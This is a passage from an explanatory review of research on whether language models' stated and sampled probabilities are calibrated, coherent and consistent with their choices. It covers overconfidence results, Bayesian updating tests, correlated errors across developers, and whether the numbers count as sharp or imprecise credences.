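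Many post-trained models were overconfident. In one family built on Mistral 7B, the base model and a version fine-tuned on example answers were better calibrated than a version also trained on preferences between answers. Preference training no longer minimises log loss, so the theory gives no reason to expect the model to stay calibrated, though it doesn't imply that calibration must get worse.

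### Stated confidence on hard questions

Users of commercial models can often see only the confidence a model states in words. *HLE-Verified* (2026) corrected faulty items in Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions, and compared models' stated confidence with their accuracy before and after the corrections.

| | Accuracy, original | Calibration error, original | Accuracy, corrected | Calibration error, corrected |
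|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 33% | 0.45 | 43% | 0.36 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30% | 0.55 | 39% | 0.46 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39% | 0.40 | 47% | 0.32 |

Some of the apparent overconfidence came from the test. On the revised items alone, GPT-5.2's calibration error fell from 0.63 to 0.28. The errors on the corrected exam are still large. A later audit, *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), found that GPT-5.6 Sol's stated confidence was about 98%, but its accuracy was about 82%. Anthropic's Fable 5 was close to calibrated in the easier of two conditions and mildly overconfident in the other.

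The gap was far wider for open mathematical problems. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 conjectures in geometric analysis that it had at least a 50% chance of settling, and to give a probability for each. The researchers removed problems that were unclear or already solved, which left 87. The average stated probability was 62%, and the model solved 10%.

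| Stated probability | Problems | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50–0.59 | 42 | 2 |
| 0.60–0.69 | 19 | 1 |
| 0.70–0.79 | 17 | 3 |
| 0.80–0.89 | 8 | 3 |
| 0.90–0.99 | 1 | 0 |

The model chose problems for which its own estimates were high, which exaggerates its overconfidence. Even if its estimates were right on average, the highest ones would include many that were too high by chance. This selection effect probably doesn't explain a gap of 51 percentage points. The estimates were still useful for ranking problems, since a solved problem had a higher stated probability than an unsolved one about 71% of the time.

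ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, report that larger models were better calibrated in every family they tested. They used the Brier score, here the average squared gap between the stated chance of being right and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0. This score also rewards accuracy. A model that is right 90% of the time and always states 0.9 scores 0.09, while one that is right 60% of the time and always states 0.6 scores 0.24, although both are perfectly calibrated. The second would do worse than the study's baseline of 0.1875 for a calibrated guesser, which five of the 15 models also failed to beat. Only a score above 0.25, such as Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's 0.367, proves miscalibration by itself. The advantage of larger models may therefore be partly that they knew more answers.

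### Updating on evidence

Language models can pick up a pattern from examples in a prompt without any change to their weights, which researchers call in-context learning. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested it against a rule that Bayesians obey. Suppose someone starts with a uniform prior over a coin's bias and sees three heads in four tosses:

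1. The probability of heads on the next toss is 2/3.
2. If that toss is heads, the probability for the following toss rises to 5/7. If it is tails, the probability falls to 4/7.
3. The expected new probability is 2/3 × 5/7 + 1/3 × 4/7 = 2/3, the same as before.

Under the martingale property, imagining future coin tosses can't change a Bayesian's prediction on average, because imagined tosses add no evidence. If a model gave heads a probability of 2/3, then moved to 0.80 after an imagined head and 0.50 after an imagined tail, its expected probability would rise to 0.70, as if it had learned from tosses it had made up.

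Falck and colleagues gave models 50 simulated coin tosses and had them generate 25 or 100 more. They checked whether the later results drifted away from the earlier ones. Over 25 tosses, most models stayed within the range expected of a Bayesian, with GPT-4 the main exception. Over 100 tosses, more models fell outside it. When the examples were numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model tested except GPT-3.5 clearly failed the check. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed when the examples were written descriptions of patients.

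The same method estimates posterior width. Each time the number of tosses in the prompt quadruples, a Bayesian's range of plausible biases should halve. For Llama 2 7B and GPT-3.5, the range shrank more slowly, and GPT-3.5 was overconfident when the prompt contained few tosses. The largest GPT-3 model and Mistral 7B came closer to the Bayesian rate.

Falck and colleagues conclude that in-context learning is not Bayesian, but there are two reasons for caution. First, as they discuss, small errors accumulate. With a 1% chance of an error at each step, a model would make at least one in 22% of 25-step runs and 63% of 100-step runs. Second, the test assumes that the tosses are interchangeable. A Bayesian who suspected that the coin was changing over time could expect the hundredth toss to differ from the next one, and would fail the test while updating perfectly. Text on the web is rarely a series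 of independent draws, so a language model may well start with a prior that allows for such changes. The failures make these models unreliable for data that are interchangeable, but they don't prove that the models update inconsistently.

Two studies looked at updating in less artificial settings. *From Evidence to Belief* (2025) found that models had high confidence when the prompt contained relevant evidence and low confidence when the evidence was irrelevant. Irrelevant evidence shouldn't change a Bayesian's confidence at all, although a model might treat it as a sign that the question is a trick. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025), every model stayed overconfident about its abilities after repeated failures in its context, but some, particularly Claude models, became much less overconfident.

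### Related questions and equivalent choices

If probabilities are coherent, the probabilities of rain and of wind add up to the probability of both plus the probability of at least one. A model that gives 0.6 for rain, 0.5 for wind, 0.4 for both and 0.8 for at least one is incoherent, because the first two add up to 1.1 and the last two to 1.2. Zhu and Griffiths (2024) used identities like this in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models* and found that models often broke them, in systematic ways that resemble human errors.

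When language models were asked for the same judgement repeatedly, their answers varied most when the average was in the middle of the scale and least when it was near 0 or 1. A believer who estimated each probability from a few remembered cases would produce this pattern. With ten cases, the standard deviation of the estimate is 0.16 for a true probability of 0.5 and 0.07 for 0.95. But any noisy answer has less room to vary near the ends of the scale, so the pattern is weak evidence of a single credence behind the noise.

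Keeling and Street point out that rewording a question can also change a model's token probabilities, for example from "Did Fincher direct *Fight Club*?" to "Is it true that Fincher directed *Fight Club*?"

The best evidence of consistency comes from choices. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, gave models 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, finding the hidden werewolf in a party game, and predicting the results of social-science experiments. For each case they asked 16 questions about one uncertain event. Three asked how likely the event was, and the other 13 asked for a decision. Twelve of the decisions were the same four choices in three forms:

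- act if the probability is above a stated threshold, such as 1/3;
- act knowing that a missed event costs twice as much as a false alarm;
- accept a bet that wins two points if the event happens and loses one if it doesn't.

Someone who only maximises the expected score would use the same threshold in all three forms. The bet, for example, is worth 2p − (1 − p) points on average, which is positive when p is above 1/3.

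Smolin and Wilder then assumed that one hidden number z, between 0 and 1, lay behind all 16 answers to a case:

log-odds of acting = a + b × (log-odds of z)

They fitted a and b for each decision, inferred z from some of a model's answers and used it to predict the rest. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked pairs of cases correctly about 80% to 95% of the time. Adding a second hidden number didn't detectably improve the predictions. In the best models, the probability stated in answer to one question gave more than 90% of the predictive performance of all the other answers combined.

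Weaker models often needed a higher probability to accept a bet than to act in the other two forms. These differences were largely absent in the strongest model, GPT-5.6 Terra. Because a and b were fitted separately, the main result shows that the answers rise and fall together, not that they express the same number. Comparing the thresholds is a stricter test. Neither analysis tests whether probabilities for different events are consistent with each other, and z might be something simpler than a belief, such as how ill a patient looks.

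### Errors shared across developers

If models from different developers give similar probabilities, the reason may be shared knowledge or shared mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) separates the two by counting only questions that both models get wrong. Suppose two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly and make unrelated errors. They would both be right on 64% of the questions and both wrong on 4%. On that 4%, they would choose the same wrong option a third of the time, so a higher rate points to shared mistakes.

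The study found that models' errors were correlated, more strongly between models that shared a developer or architecture and between more accurate models. Goel and colleagues (2025) proposed a related measure that likewise corrects for accuracy, but also counts agreement on correct answers and uses the models' output probabilities. Neither correction is perfect, because some wrong options are closer to the truth than others, and better models may choose them for that reason.

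Still, agreement between models from different developers has a similar weakness to agreement within an ensemble trained by one recipe, because shared errors don't show up as disagreement. If capable models increasingly make the same mistakes, a narrow range of probabilities across developers' models doesn't establish that any of those probabilities is well supported.

### Are the numbers credences at all?

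Keeling and Street argue that researchers who attribute confidence to a language model usually mean it literally, as a mental state that helps explain behaviour. They find it plausible that these models have such states, but consider the evidence inconclusive. A probe that predicts from a network's activations whether a sentence is true could be detecting something like desires that happen to correlate with truth. Keeling and Street also argue that, even if models have credences, none of the three techniques has been shown to measure them. They say nobody has explained, for example, why the frequencies from repeated sampling should reflect a credence.

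The theory of Nakkiran and colleagues fills part of that gap by explaining why a base model's answer frequencies should match how often its answers are right. It does not provide the link Keeling and Street were asking for, between those frequencies and a state inside the model.

Smolin and Wilder avoid the question of inner states by starting from interpretationism, the view that a system has beliefs if we can predict its actions well enough by assuming that it is rational and has those beliefs. They accept that a sceptic could grant all their results and still deny that the models believe anything.

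*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) raises a problem for this view too. We can often infer an animal's beliefs from its actions because we know roughly what it wants. With a language model, we are uncertain about both the goals and the beliefs, and in ordinary conversation its only actions are what it writes. When it contradicts itself, it isn't obvious which statement to treat as the belief. Smolin and Wilder reduce this problem by stating the payoffs in the prompt, but that only works if the model adopts them. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, models were risk averse, so a model that turns down a favourable bet may be cautious rather than doubtful.

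### Sharp, imprecise or neither

The best argument for the sharp reading is that a single credence predicts many choices in the strongest models. The bets also provide some evidence against an imprecise alternative. Suppose a model's credence is the range from 0.3 to 0.5, and it judges each option by its worst expected result within that range, a common rule for imprecise credences. It would decline the bet above, whose worst expected result is a loss of 0.1 points. But when a missed event costs 2 and a false alarm costs 1, it would act, because the worst expected cost is 0.7 if it acts and 1.0 if it doesn't. A sharp credence of 0.4 favours both taking the bet and acting in the second case. The weaker models' reluctance to bet fits the imprecise pattern, though risk aversion or poor instruction-following would also explain it. The strongest model showed little of this reluctance.

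The imprecise reading has better support when a model reasons before answering. Smolin and Wilder had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reason about the same case several times, and asked for a probability several times after each chain of reasoning. About half the variation in the answers came from which chain the model had followed. Sampling also gives each probability a weight, so although one could treat the probabilities as a set, such as 0.4 to 0.7, they can still be averaged into one sharp number, as a Bayesian posterior can.

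Different wordings make a better set because there is no natural reason to give one more weight than another. But someone still has to choose which wordings to include, and one strange prompt could widen the range without any change in the model. The width also may not reflect missing knowledge. A model that gives 98% for every wording has a very narrow range, even if it is right only 82% of the time.

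Withholding both descriptions is reasonable for the older models, whose probabilities broke basic identities and drifted as the models generated their own data. It is harder to defend for the strongest recent models when they face a decision about one event. But the failures of coherence and updating come mostly from models released by early 2024, and the 2026 study that successfully predicted models' choices didn't repeat the martingale and identity tests. The sharp reading is a good summary of how the newer models choose, but researchers still need to run those tests on them to learn whether it also describes how they learn.
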